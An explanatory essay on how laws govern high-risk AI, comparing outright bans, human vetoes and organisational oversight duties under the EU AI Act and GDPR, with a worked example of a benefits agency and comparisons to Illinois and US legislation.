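# Prohibition, human veto or organisational requirements: how laws can govern high-risk AI

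## The three options and how they differ

AI is high-risk where its errors can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. Companies and public bodies use such systems to sort job applicants, score borrowers, assess welfare claims, search for suspects and read medical scans. Legislators who want to limit the harm have three main options. A prohibition forbids a use outright. A human veto requires that a person be able to block an AI output before it takes effect. Organisational requirements are duties to design a system so that people can oversee it, and to assign, train, empower and support those people.

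The European Union's AI Act uses all three options, which makes it the obvious law for comparing them. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa also require some human involvement in AI-driven decisions, but in less specific terms than the Act, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025).

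### One agency, one million claims

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A national benefits agency receives one million claims for unemployment benefit a year, or about 4,000 every working day. It buys an AI system from a software company. The system reads each application, checks it against other government databases, and decides whether the applicant qualifies and for how much. The agency then pays or sends a refusal.

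A prohibition would remove the system, so case handlers would decide all one million claims themselves. A strict human veto would let the system draft every decision, but a case handler would have to approve each one before the agency paid or refused the claim. Organisational requirements would let the system keep deciding claims, but the software company would have to build in ways to monitor and overrule it, and the agency would have to appoint competent people to do so.

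### What each option demands, and what an inspector would look for

With a prohibition, the legislature makes one judgement for every case before any system runs. Agency staff do not assess individual outputs, because the system should not be producing any. An inspector has to establish that the system exists, that the agency runs it and that it does what the law forbids. The first two are usually easy, but the third can be hard because some bans depend on what a system is used for, and an inspector cannot determine that from the software.

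A human veto puts a person between the output and its effect. In the strict form, nothing takes effect until that person approves it. An inspector can test this directly by submitting a dummy claim, leaving it unapproved and checking whether a letter still goes out. The logs should also record who approved each real claim and when, but they won't show whether that person read the file. A case handler who clicks "approve" 300 times in a morning leaves the same record as one who thinks about every claim, except perhaps for the timestamps.

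Organisational requirements leave the system running and don't settle in advance which outputs a person looks at. They concern the arrangements around it, so the people involved act at several different times. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that grew out of a research seminar on human oversight, separate three layers:

- Real-time oversight works on single outputs, before harm occurs. At the agency, a case handler notices that the system has misread an applicant's work history and corrects the decision.
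- Systemic oversight works on results across many cases. An analyst sees in a month of data that the system refuses part-time workers far too often, and has it retrained or switched off.
- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. A compliance officer reads claimants' complaints and orders the retraining that the agency's contract or the law demands.

A human veto covers only real-time oversight. This is a serious limit because some errors can't be seen in individual cases. For example, a reviewer can't tell from one part-time worker's refusal whether the system is refusing part-time workers systematically.

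Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, but inputs are much easier for an inspector to check. Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, for instance, deployers must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must keep the system's logs for at least six months. An inspector can ask for the names, training records and logs. These don't show whether the trained people catch wrong refusals, and finding that out takes something like an experiment. Langer and colleagues describe compliance testing as a range that runs from checklists (is there a stop button, did the overseer receive training?) to trials in which overseers monitor a system for a set period and testers count the errors they detect. Checklists are cheap but may certify oversight that doesn't work. Trials measure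 the right thing, but they need specialists, and their results may not carry over to another agency or another version of the software.

### Approving every output is not the same as being able to stop the system

People often use "human in the loop" for two different arrangements. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish them by the person's causal role. In the first, the process cannot produce an effective decision without the person's contribution. In the second, the system produces decisions by default, and the person can step in to prevent or change them. A widely used scale of automation levels treats these as neighbouring steps. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to object. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between the two, and they seem right.

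The simplest way to tell a gate from a switch is by what happens when the person does nothing. If every case handler at the agency is off sick for a day, a gate leaves 4,000 claims in a queue, and the delay does real harm to someone waiting for rent money. A switch lets 4,000 decisions go out unchecked, along with any errors in them.

Switches also differ in how early they work. The agency could hold each decision for two days, during which a handler may block it. This still counts as a human veto, though a weaker form, because the handler can block the decision before it takes effect. Alternatively, the agency could give a supervisor a dashboard and a button that stops the whole system, but the supervisor would often learn of a wrong refusal only after the claimant had. For Baum and Laux, the test is whether the person can intervene before the output takes effect, however much time has passed.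 A weekly batch that the agency releases only after review passes, but a review of yesterday's logs fails because it can only improve later decisions.

The AI Act mostly requires that overseers be able to intervene, and by default nobody has to approve a system's outputs. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, providers must deliver a high-risk system in such a way that overseers can, as appropriate and proportionate, disregard, override or reverse an output and stop the system. An overseer could reverse a refusal weeks after the claimant received it, so the article's wording does not clearly guarantee even the weaker form of veto for each output.

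The same article requires human approval before action in only one case. When a remote biometric system identifies a person, for example by face, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule exempts police, migration, border and asylum uses where the law considers the double check disproportionate. Outside the AI Act, many lawyers read Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, as requiring human approval, because it restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing".

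Requiring a person to approve every output may not protect people better than giving an overseer a switch to stop the system, although it sounds stricter. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared overseer with a switch can give stronger protection than a person who rubber-stamps every output. Their argument is based on the structure of the two roles, and whether it holds at a real agency depends on how often reviewers catch errors in each.

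### Where the AI Act puts the agency

The Act sorts AI by risk, and only its two upper levels matter for this comparison. At the top are the prohibited practices in Article 5. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview counts nine, among them social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. Below them are the high-risk systems, which are legal under conditions. A system can enter that class by two routes:

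- Annex III lists uses, in areas such as recruitment, education, credit, public benefits, biometrics, policing, migration and the courts.
- Annex I lists product laws. AI falls in the high-risk class here if it is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the product needs a third-party safety assessment. Medical devices, toys and lifts are examples.

Some products on the Annex I list stay almost entirely under their own sectoral rules. Machinery has been one of them since July 2026, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery regulation.

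Annex III covers the benefits agency's system. Point 5(a), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies to systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. So the prohibition in the example is hypothetical under EU law, unless the agency's scoring method amounts to a banned practice such as social scoring.

Leaving the final decision to a case handler would not change the system's classification. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance gives the example of a system that only recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit and leaves the decision to a case handler, and it treats that system as high-risk. A tool that only translates applications can escape the high-risk duties because it doesn't assess anyone's eligibility. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the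 classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law firm's note from 20 November, the draft takes the same position on human involvement in general. The Commission had not adopted the final version by then. If the final version keeps that position, an agency cannot avoid its organisational duties by adding a human veto.

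Those duties are split between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service. The deployer uses it under its own authority. Here the software company is the provider and the agency is the deployer. The split matters because the provider decides what an overseer can see and do on the screen, while the deployer decides who the overseers are and how many claims they get. An agency that commissions its own system and puts it into service can have both sets of duties.

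### Which rules apply, and from when

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were late, and it added new prohibitions. The dates are now these:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight prohibitions apply |
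| 2 December 2026 | Prohibitions apply to AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

As of December 2026, providers and deployers must comply with the Act's prohibitions but not its oversight duties. No regulator has yet had occasion to enforce Article 14 or Article 26.

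For many systems the duties will apply later still, or never. Under the transitional rule in Article 111(2), a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service when the duties start to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The prohibitions still apply to these systems. The transitional rule works by type and model, so according to the recitals, a provider that has lawfully marketed a single unit may keep selling units of the same design without meeting the new requirements. The relevant recital gives no threshold for a "significant" change, so it is unclear how the rule applies to systems that vendors retrain every few months.

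The postponement also widened this exemption. The earlier wording, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* page shows beside the new one, exempted systems marketed before 2 August 2026. The cut-off now moves with the start of the duties, so providers have sixteen more months for Annex III systems, and two more years for Annex I products, to put a design on the market under the old conditions.

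Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. If the benefits agency starts using its system in June 2027 and the software company leaves the design alone, both have until that date. If the company substantially redesigns the system in 2028, the duties apply from that point. If the agency instead waits and buys a newly released model in January 2028, the duties apply from the first claim it processes. By contrast, a private bank that installs a credit-scoring system in June 2027 and never significantly changes it has no deadline.

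## How prohibitions of AI uses are written and enforced

A ban on an AI use has five parts: a forbidden act, definitions, exceptions, an enforcer and a penalty. Nearly all the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act forbid anyone to place a listed system on the EU market, put it into service or use it. These bans cover both providers and deployers, and they let a regulator stop a sale before any customer uses the product. The ban on live facial recognition by police covers only its use.

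The definitions cause most of the difficulty. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) need more than 130 pages to explain them, and the guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The Commission wants a narrow reading of the bans because breaches carry the Act's highest fines. In its examples, a single fact often decides the case:

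| Practice | Banned | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | An insurer prices life cover using unrelated spending data from a customer's bank | A car insurer moderately raises a premium because a device in the car records speeding |
| Emotion recognition | A call centre tracks its employees' anger by voice | The call centre tracks its customers' anger by voice |
| Face scraping | A crawler collects every face it finds for a recognition database | A crawler looks for images of one particular criminal |
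| Live facial recognition | Police scan a street for a shoplifter | Police look for a kidnapped child, with a national law and an authorisation behind them |

*Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), a law article, distinguishes between absolute and relative prohibitions in Article 5 and describes the provision's restrictive scope as limited. That seems fair, because most of the bans apply only to uses that meet all of several conditions.

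### Social scoring

The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring covers private companies as well as governments, but it applies only under strict conditions. The system must evaluate or classify people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score must lead to worse treatment for someone. That treatment must also either occur in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

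The benefits agency from the earlier example could cross this line without buying a new system. Suppose it adds a fraud score to its eligibility checks. According to the European Commission, a welfare agency may estimate fraud risk from lawfully collected data that is relevant to the benefit, but not from data with no apparent connection to fraud, such as a spouse's nationality, an internet connection or behaviour on social media. Adding one such variable could therefore turn a lawful system into a prohibited one, and an inspector would have to examine the input variables to detect the change.

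The ban still applies when the agency's officials combine the score with their own assessment, provided the score plays a sufficiently important role in the result. If an authority investigates, the provider and the deployer must show that the scoring is legitimate.

The terms "unrelated" and "disproportionate" leave a lot to judgement. Some cases are easy, such as a municipality that withdraws benefits from residents partly because they returned library books late. Others will require looking closely at the purpose, the data and the law of the sector. The Commission suggests that meeting the high-risk requirements, including human oversight, can help keep a scoring system out of the prohibited class. Those requirements don't apply until December 2027, so for now providers and deployers have to argue without them that a system isn't prohibited.

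### Emotion recognition and face scraping

Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, and schools and universities may not use it to infer students' emotions. The European Commission reads "workplace" broadly enough to include job applicants and volunteers. It does not count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, so a system that warns lorry drivers when they are tired is legal.

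The Commission also limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. The ban therefore covers software that detects anger in the rhythm of an employee's typing but not software that detects it in the wording of their emails, although a manager could learn much the same thing from either. The ban's text doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission takes the limit from the Act's separate definition of an emotion recognition system, and a court could disagree.

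The Commission also reads the exception for medical and safety reasons narrowly. An employer may not monitor staff for burnout or general stress. It might be allowed to detect stress in someone who handles dangerous chemicals, but not to reuse the data in a performance review. A call centre may analyse its employees' emotions to train them, as long as the results never reach the people who decide on promotion. The same software is legal or illegal depending on who receives its output, so an inspector has to trace where the data goes within the company.

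The ban on face scraping covers AI tools that build or expand facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV footage. A company can't avoid the ban by scraping images of one group of people after another until it has covered everyone. The ban doesn't cover voice recordings, or face collections that developers use only to train image generators that depict fictitious people. It also doesn't cover databases that companies completed before February 2025 and no longer expand through indiscriminate scraping.

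Data protection law still governs those older databases, and the Commission considers untargeted scraping for face recognition already unlawful under that law. The ban goes further by also covering companies that sell the scraping tool without running it. Its maximum fine is 7% of turnover, compared with 4% under the GDPR.

### Intimate images and child abuse material

Two prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. Many general image generators could produce both kinds of material if their developers took no precautions, so banning every system capable of producing them would have removed many ordinary products from the market.

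The legislators instead wrote separate tests for providers and deployers, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page reproduces. A provider breaks the law if the system's intended purpose is to make such material. It also breaks the law if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the material without significant technical modification and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the material, so accidental output doesn't count.

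For a general image generator, this ban is close to an organisational requirement. The recitals list safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs, detecting abuse and acting on reports. Under the recitals, whether safeguards are adequate depends on the state of the art, so a filter that is good enough in 2026 may not be in 2028. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's note, infers that a provider relying only on its terms of use would struggle to show that its safeguards are adequate.

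The ban on intimate material does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, or edits that change only the background or brightness of an existing picture. Doctors may use realistic depictions for diagnosis and treatment, and in an emergency they may do so even when the patient cannot consent. Police who need abuse material for an investigation, and testers who check whether a system's safeguards work, can rely on a defence in national law where one exists.

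The AI Act leaves a large gap because it places no deployer obligations on individuals who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home may commit a crime under national law, but the AI Act can apply only to the company behind the app.

### Fines, enforcers and the record so far

A breach of Article 5 can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% figure is the higher one for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies, as Legal 500 notes. A company selling a "nudification" app with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk at most €140,000 under the Act, which seems a weak deterrent for the businesses most likely to sell one.

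Each member state decides whether regulators can fine its public bodies, and by how much, so the benefits agency may pay nothing, depending on the country. An order to stop using the system would probably worry the agency more than a fine. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam makes a similar point about businesses and expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year of enforcement.

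National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, enforce most of Article 5. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the EU's own institutions. With some exceptions, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive responsibility for providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model and for those whose system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office would handle a nudification feature in a big platform's chatbot, while a national authority would usually handle a small app built on someone else's model.

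The AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to give it access to a system. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. The Office was due to gain 38 staff to monitor AI companies, according to AP's *EU to Crack Down on AI Deepfakes, Illicit Imagery and Hacking* (2026).

Enforcement started slowly. The original bans took effect in February 2025, but the penalty rules did not apply until that August. Member states also had to designate their authorities by then, and some missed the deadline. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) dates the start of enforcement by the AI Office and national authorities to 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office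 sent its first formal information requests under the Act on 29 August, but that these concerned the safety, training data and copyright compliance of general-purpose models.

No regulator appears to have announced a fine under Article 5 by early December 2026. This could mean that companies have obeyed the bans or that regulators have not looked for violations.

The Commission's most visible action on sexual deepfakes has used a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X under that act, after manipulated sexual images linked to X's Grok tool appeared on the platform. On the day the new bans took effect, it asked Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).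 The Commission's guidelines on the new bans are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

### Live facial recognition: a ban that works as an approval procedure

Article 5 forbids police to use "real-time remote biometric identification" in publicly accessible spaces. In practice this mostly means cameras that compare people's faces with a watchlist as they walk past. The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage, which count as high-risk instead.

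The exceptions let police use the technology after all, if they complete these steps:

1. **National law.** The country must first pass a law that permits the use. The Act's exceptions do not authorise anything by themselves, according to the European Commission, so without such a law the ban is complete. A country may adopt all of the exceptions, some or none, and may set stricter conditions.
2. **Purpose.** Police must have one of three aims. They may search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may try to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. Or they may look for a suspect or offender in one of 16 types of serious crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country.
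3. **Preparation.** The police force assesses the effects on fundamental rights and registers the system in an EU database.
4. **Authorisation.** The force sends a reasoned request to a court or an independent administrative authority, whose decision is binding. That body may approve only a use that is necessary and proportionate, with limits on its duration, area and targets.
5. **Use.** Officers may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are targeting. They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects for someone on the basis of the match alone.
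6. **Reporting.** The force notifies the market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use, and those authorities report to the Commission every year.

In an urgent case, police may start first and request authorisation within 24 hours. If the court refuses, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results.

In one of the Commission's examples of what the court has to decide, police want to put cameras at the entrances to a city festival and check every visitor against a list of wanted people. This is illegal because they are only hoping that someone on the list turns up. If they have a photograph of one man wanted for drug trafficking under a European Arrest Warrant, and reason to believe he will attend, using the same cameras may be legal.

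The legislature has set the general rule, and a judge decides whether each operation may go ahead. The protection therefore depends on how carefully judges read the requests. If a court approved nearly every request, the ban would have little practical effect. Judges would also mostly hear the police's side, since the people whose faces the cameras will scan cannot object in advance. The judge approves the operation as a whole, which may involve thousands of faces, and officers still have to check the individual matches.

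### Illinois: one statute with a ban, a veto and permitted uses

In August 2025, Illinois adopted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, a law on AI in therapy. The act combines a prohibition with a human veto, though people often describe it simply as a ban on AI therapy.

In Illinois, nobody may offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed professionals may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect emotions or mental states. However, AI may generate treatment plans and therapeutic recommendations subject to a strict human veto, which means the professional must review and approve them.

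AI may also help with scheduling, billing, record-keeping and similar tasks, for which the professional remains fully responsible. If the tool works from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first receive written notice and give consent. The state's professional licensing department enforces the law, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

Illinois and the EU treat emotion recognition in almost opposite ways. The EU bans it at work and in education but makes an exception for medical use, while Illinois bars therapists from using it. The Illinois definitions are also easier to apply in one respect, because looking up whether a person holds a licence is simpler for an inspector than deciding whether two social contexts are related.

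The law's weak point is its reliance on the word "therapy". It exempts religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. A company could market much the same chatbot as a wellness companion, and the regulator would have to argue about what the product actually does.

### When a definition reaches too far

Narrow definitions leave gaps, but broad ones can ban products unintentionally. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which has not passed, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits.

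Sanders has called AI a national emergency. Anyone who fears losing control of superintelligent AI has reason to want its precursors banned too, since a ban that took effect only once such a system existed might come too late. But ordinary products may share traits with these precursors. Reason magazine argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. This would target an activity rather than a list of traits, but legislators would still have to decide how much AI help in coding the next model counts as AI building AI. Another way to narrow a ban is to exempt systems with adequate safeguards, as the EU's rules on intimate images do for systems capable of producing them. That only works where safeguards can reliably prevent the harm, and supporters of a superintelligence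 ban doubt that they can do so for superintelligence.

### Should machines never make some judgements?

Albert and Brown (2024) argue in *Beyond the Iudex Threshold* that the law should prohibit machines from making certain high-risk judgements. They are concerned with systems whose learned behaviour goes beyond what their creators programmed or intended. They say such a system has no ethical sense and has not absorbed social norms. Developers can't fix this by programming in the rules, because there are too many and because people use judgement about when and how strictly to follow them. For instance, judges sometimes show mercy, which laws allow.

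For AI judgements they would not ban, they propose regulation in proportion to risk, with human overseers acting as the machine's conscience. They expect self-driving cars to need little oversight.

The claim that machines cannot handle norms is stronger for a credit-scoring model, which has no notion of mercy, than for a current language model, which can discuss mercy at length and apply a norm to an unfamiliar case, sometimes quite well. It has therefore weakened since 2024. The objection about who is entitled to judge remains, because someone who thinks that only a person answerable to the community should send another person to prison won't change their mind when the software improves.

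The EU uses both kinds of argument to justify banning emotion recognition. The AI Act's recitals call the technology unreliable across cultures and individuals, and intrusive where employers and schools hold power over people. Better technology would be more reliable but also more intrusive, because employers could read employees' feelings accurately instead of guessing.

In *Automation Rights*, law professor Lobel (2024) criticises bans on the grounds that legislators judge AI in absolute terms and ignore the harm done by the human alternative. Lobel argues that they should compare the two on accuracy, access, explainability, how easily people can trace failures, prospects for improvement and liability. Where machines do better, Lobel says, the law should sometimes require automation and even forbid human intervention. Aviation already has a rule of this type, which lets aircraft fly with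 only a thousand feet of vertical separation if they use autopilot and sufficiently accurate instruments.

The measures Lobel criticises include the bans on facial recognition that San Francisco, Oakland, Boston and Portland, Oregon, have passed. Lobel also criticises a California bill that would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2023 and a nearly identical one in 2024. Lobel defends the veto partly by citing a federal estimate that human error accounts for 94% of serious crashes. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the federal analysis assigned the last critical failure before a crash to the driver in 94% of cases but warned against reading this as the cause. The analysis also did not test whether a machine would have avoided those crashes.

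Still, where someone has to do the job anyway, it is reasonable to demand a comparison, and the decision should take into account the harm of forgoing AI. If a legislature banned the benefits agency's system, the case handlers who took over would make mistakes too. If Illinois keeps a chatbot away from someone who can't get a therapist, that person may get no help at all.

But the objection has little force against several of the bans in Article 5, because they forbid things that are not worth doing by any means. A nudification app does no useful task better than a person, and when the law stops a company from collecting billions of images of faces, nobody has to collect them by hand instead. Principled bans of this kind are the easiest to defend, and the hardest are those that remove one way of doing necessary work.

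### What still needs oversight after a ban

Enforcing a ban requires finding out whether the forbidden use continues, and that depends largely on who can see it. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself online can complain. A job applicant probably does not know that interview software scored her enthusiasm, and a claimant probably does not know that a fraud score led to the refusal of a claim. Regulators who wait for complaints will therefore hear less about banned practices that the people affected cannot see.

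Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain to a market surveillance authority. The AI Office has its own complaints tool for systems within its remit, but complainants must identify themselves, according to Help Net Security. A separate whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports from people with professional ties to companies the Office supervises. An employee who learns that a supermarket is tracking cashiers' moods would normally have to report it to a national authority. For hidden uses like this, inspectors need to ask for the system's purpose, its inputs and a list of who receives its results, without waiting for a victim to complain.

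Providers are also partly responsible for preventing prohibited uses. The European Commission expects a company that sells emotion recognition for lawful purposes to act if it learns that a customer is using it on its employees. Providers can exclude such uses in their terms and explain the limits in their instructions. They can also check how customers use a system hosted on their own platform, but may never learn of a prohibited use if they sold a copy that runs on the customer's computers.

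Exceptions need continuing attention because a lawful use can become a prohibited one. For example, a stadium that scans the crowd for aggressive behaviour will inevitably also film its security guards at work. The Commission treats this as outside the emotion recognition ban, but the stadium must take precautions against screening its employees and make sure they suffer no harm from it. If a manager later asks for the guards' results, the stadium is running a prohibited system, even though the cameras and software have not changed.

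## How laws give a human the power to block an AI decision

A legislature that chooses a human veto instead of a ban has five things to decide. At the benefits agency they look like this:

- Which outputs need review? The agency could send case handlers all 4,000 of a day's decisions, or only the refusals.
- Who reviews them? It could be a new clerk, an experienced handler or two people working separately.
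- What must the reviewer look at? Reading the system's recommendation is quick, but reading the application and its supporting documents isn't.
- How long does the reviewer have? If 50 handlers share 4,000 claims over a seven-hour day, each claim gets about five minutes.
- What happens if the reviewer does nothing? The claim could wait, go through anyway or pass to someone else.

None of the laws below appears to set a minimum review time per case, though a reviewer with only ten seconds can't make much use of the powers these laws grant.

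### Blocking, deciding and working together

The power to block an output is not the same as the power to decide a case. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, make the difference precise with an idea from computability theory, the study of what machines can calculate. An oracle machine is an imaginary computer that can pause, put a question to an outside source (the "oracle") and continue with the answer. Here the AI system and its workflow are the machine, and the person is the oracle. A question is "real" only if different answers could lead to different final outputs. An emergency stop doesn't count, because it produces no output. This gives three types of human involvement:

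- In trivial monitoring, the machine asks no real questions. The person can only let it finish or halt it. At the agency, a handler could hold back a refusal letter but could not grant the claim.
- In endpoint action, the machine asks one real question, and the answer becomes the output. The handler sees the system's assessment and decides whether to pay, and how much.
- In involved interaction, the machine asks several real questions, with no limit fixed in advance. The system might ask about a gap in someone's work history, recalculate after the handler has phoned the claimant, and then ask about something else.

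Mathematicians call the last two many-one and Turing reductions. The absence of a limit matters because a designer can combine a fixed series of questions into one. Twenty yes-or-no questions, for example, become a single choice among 2^20, or 1,048,576, options. Chiodo and colleagues point out that no person could handle that choice in practice. The formal type of a set-up is therefore not enough to show whether a person can do the job.

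Under these definitions, a bare veto is trivial monitoring. "Trivial" is meant in the mathematical sense, not as "unimportant", since halting a system can prevent a disaster. But a bare veto is enough only where doing nothing is acceptable. If a guard blocks a false face match, nobody gets stopped, but if a claims handler blocks a wrong refusal, the claimant still has no money until someone makes a different decision. Laws on benefits, credit or medical cover therefore need to let the reviewer decide the case as well as block the output.

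The types also tend to fail differently. People who only monitor get tired, trust the machine too much or lack the courage to stop it. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but did not warn the driver until 0.2 seconds before impact, about human reaction time. Endpoint action depends heavily on what the system shows the person. When Notre-Dame caught fire in 2019, the alarm (which involved no AI) sent the monitoring office the word "fire" without an exact location. A guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building, and staff did not call the fire brigade until more than 30 minutes after the first alarm.

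Chiodo and colleagues want the law to require at least endpoint action and ideally involved interaction, because someone who takes part early may notice, say, that a credit system is using an irrelevant postcode. They acknowledge that when each answer changes the next question, it becomes hard to work out who caused a mistake. Their preference also assumes that people contribute well, and five minutes a claim leaves little time for a conversation. An inspector could easily establish that a person takes part, but would struggle to verify that the interaction is meaningful, because the system could ask pointless questions or ignore the answer to a good one.

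### Article 22 of the GDPR: when a score is the decision

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

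The article's prohibition does not apply if a person really takes part in the decision before it takes effect. Where an exception permits full automation, a person may become involved only afterwards, when the affected person asks for it. This right to a review is weaker than a veto because the decision has already taken effect.

Article 22 doesn't specify who the human must be, what that person must read or how long the review should take. The EU's data protection authorities filled some of this gap in guidelines from 2018, which call for meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

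The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) that lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

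If the CJEU had accepted that argument, SCHUFA would have owed the applicant no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't have explained a score whose workings it didn't know. The Court instead read "decision" broadly enough to include the score, where the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Calculating the score was therefore an automated decision, and unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied. The Court also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody has complained.

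Chiodo and colleagues describe the ruling as one about a lender's employee who considered only the score. But the court placed the decision one step earlier, at the agency, and didn't examine any employee's work. This is more powerful because the lender can't undo it by hiring a reviewer who follows the score.

The ruling's reach is less clear. As Verfassungsblog (2023) noted, the difficult point was whether a score can be a decision, and the Court settled it by relying on the German court's description of how lenders behave. Following the score in "almost all cases" is enough, but the Court set no threshold, so it is unclear whether the ruling covers a lender that overrides a third of low scores. A high rate of agreement also doesn't prove that a lender depends on the score. A lender that studied every applicant from scratch might refuse nearly everyone with a low score because they are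 bad risks.

The Court was worried about a gap between three parties (applicant, scorer and lender), whereas the benefits agency runs the system and issues the decisions itself. For the agency, the only question is whether its case handlers take a real part in those decisions.

### Has anyone amended Article 22?

Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, still applies in its original wording, but the European Commission has proposed changing it in the Digital Omnibus. This package is separate from the one that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the first compromise draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change.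 The Council agreed its position on 21 October, but The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reported that the Parliament had yet to adopt one. The proposed change could return in the negotiations.

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. For most data, the change lifted the advance restriction on significant decisions that are solely automated but kept human review on request. Organisations may now make these decisions as long as they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

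### Two people for each face match

Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires two people to confirm a remote biometric match before the deployer acts on it. This is much closer to a strict human veto, because the deployer may not act if nobody checks the match. The two people must have the necessary competence, training and authority, but the article doesn't list what they must examine, so both could be comparing the same blurry pair of photographs.

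A second reviewer catches fewer false matches if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1%. But a false match often arises because two people look alike, so the same matches may fool both reviewers, and the figure could stay close to 10%. Requiring both to confirm a match also means that more true matches are rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of true matches, and their mistakes are independent, the pair will reject almost 10%.

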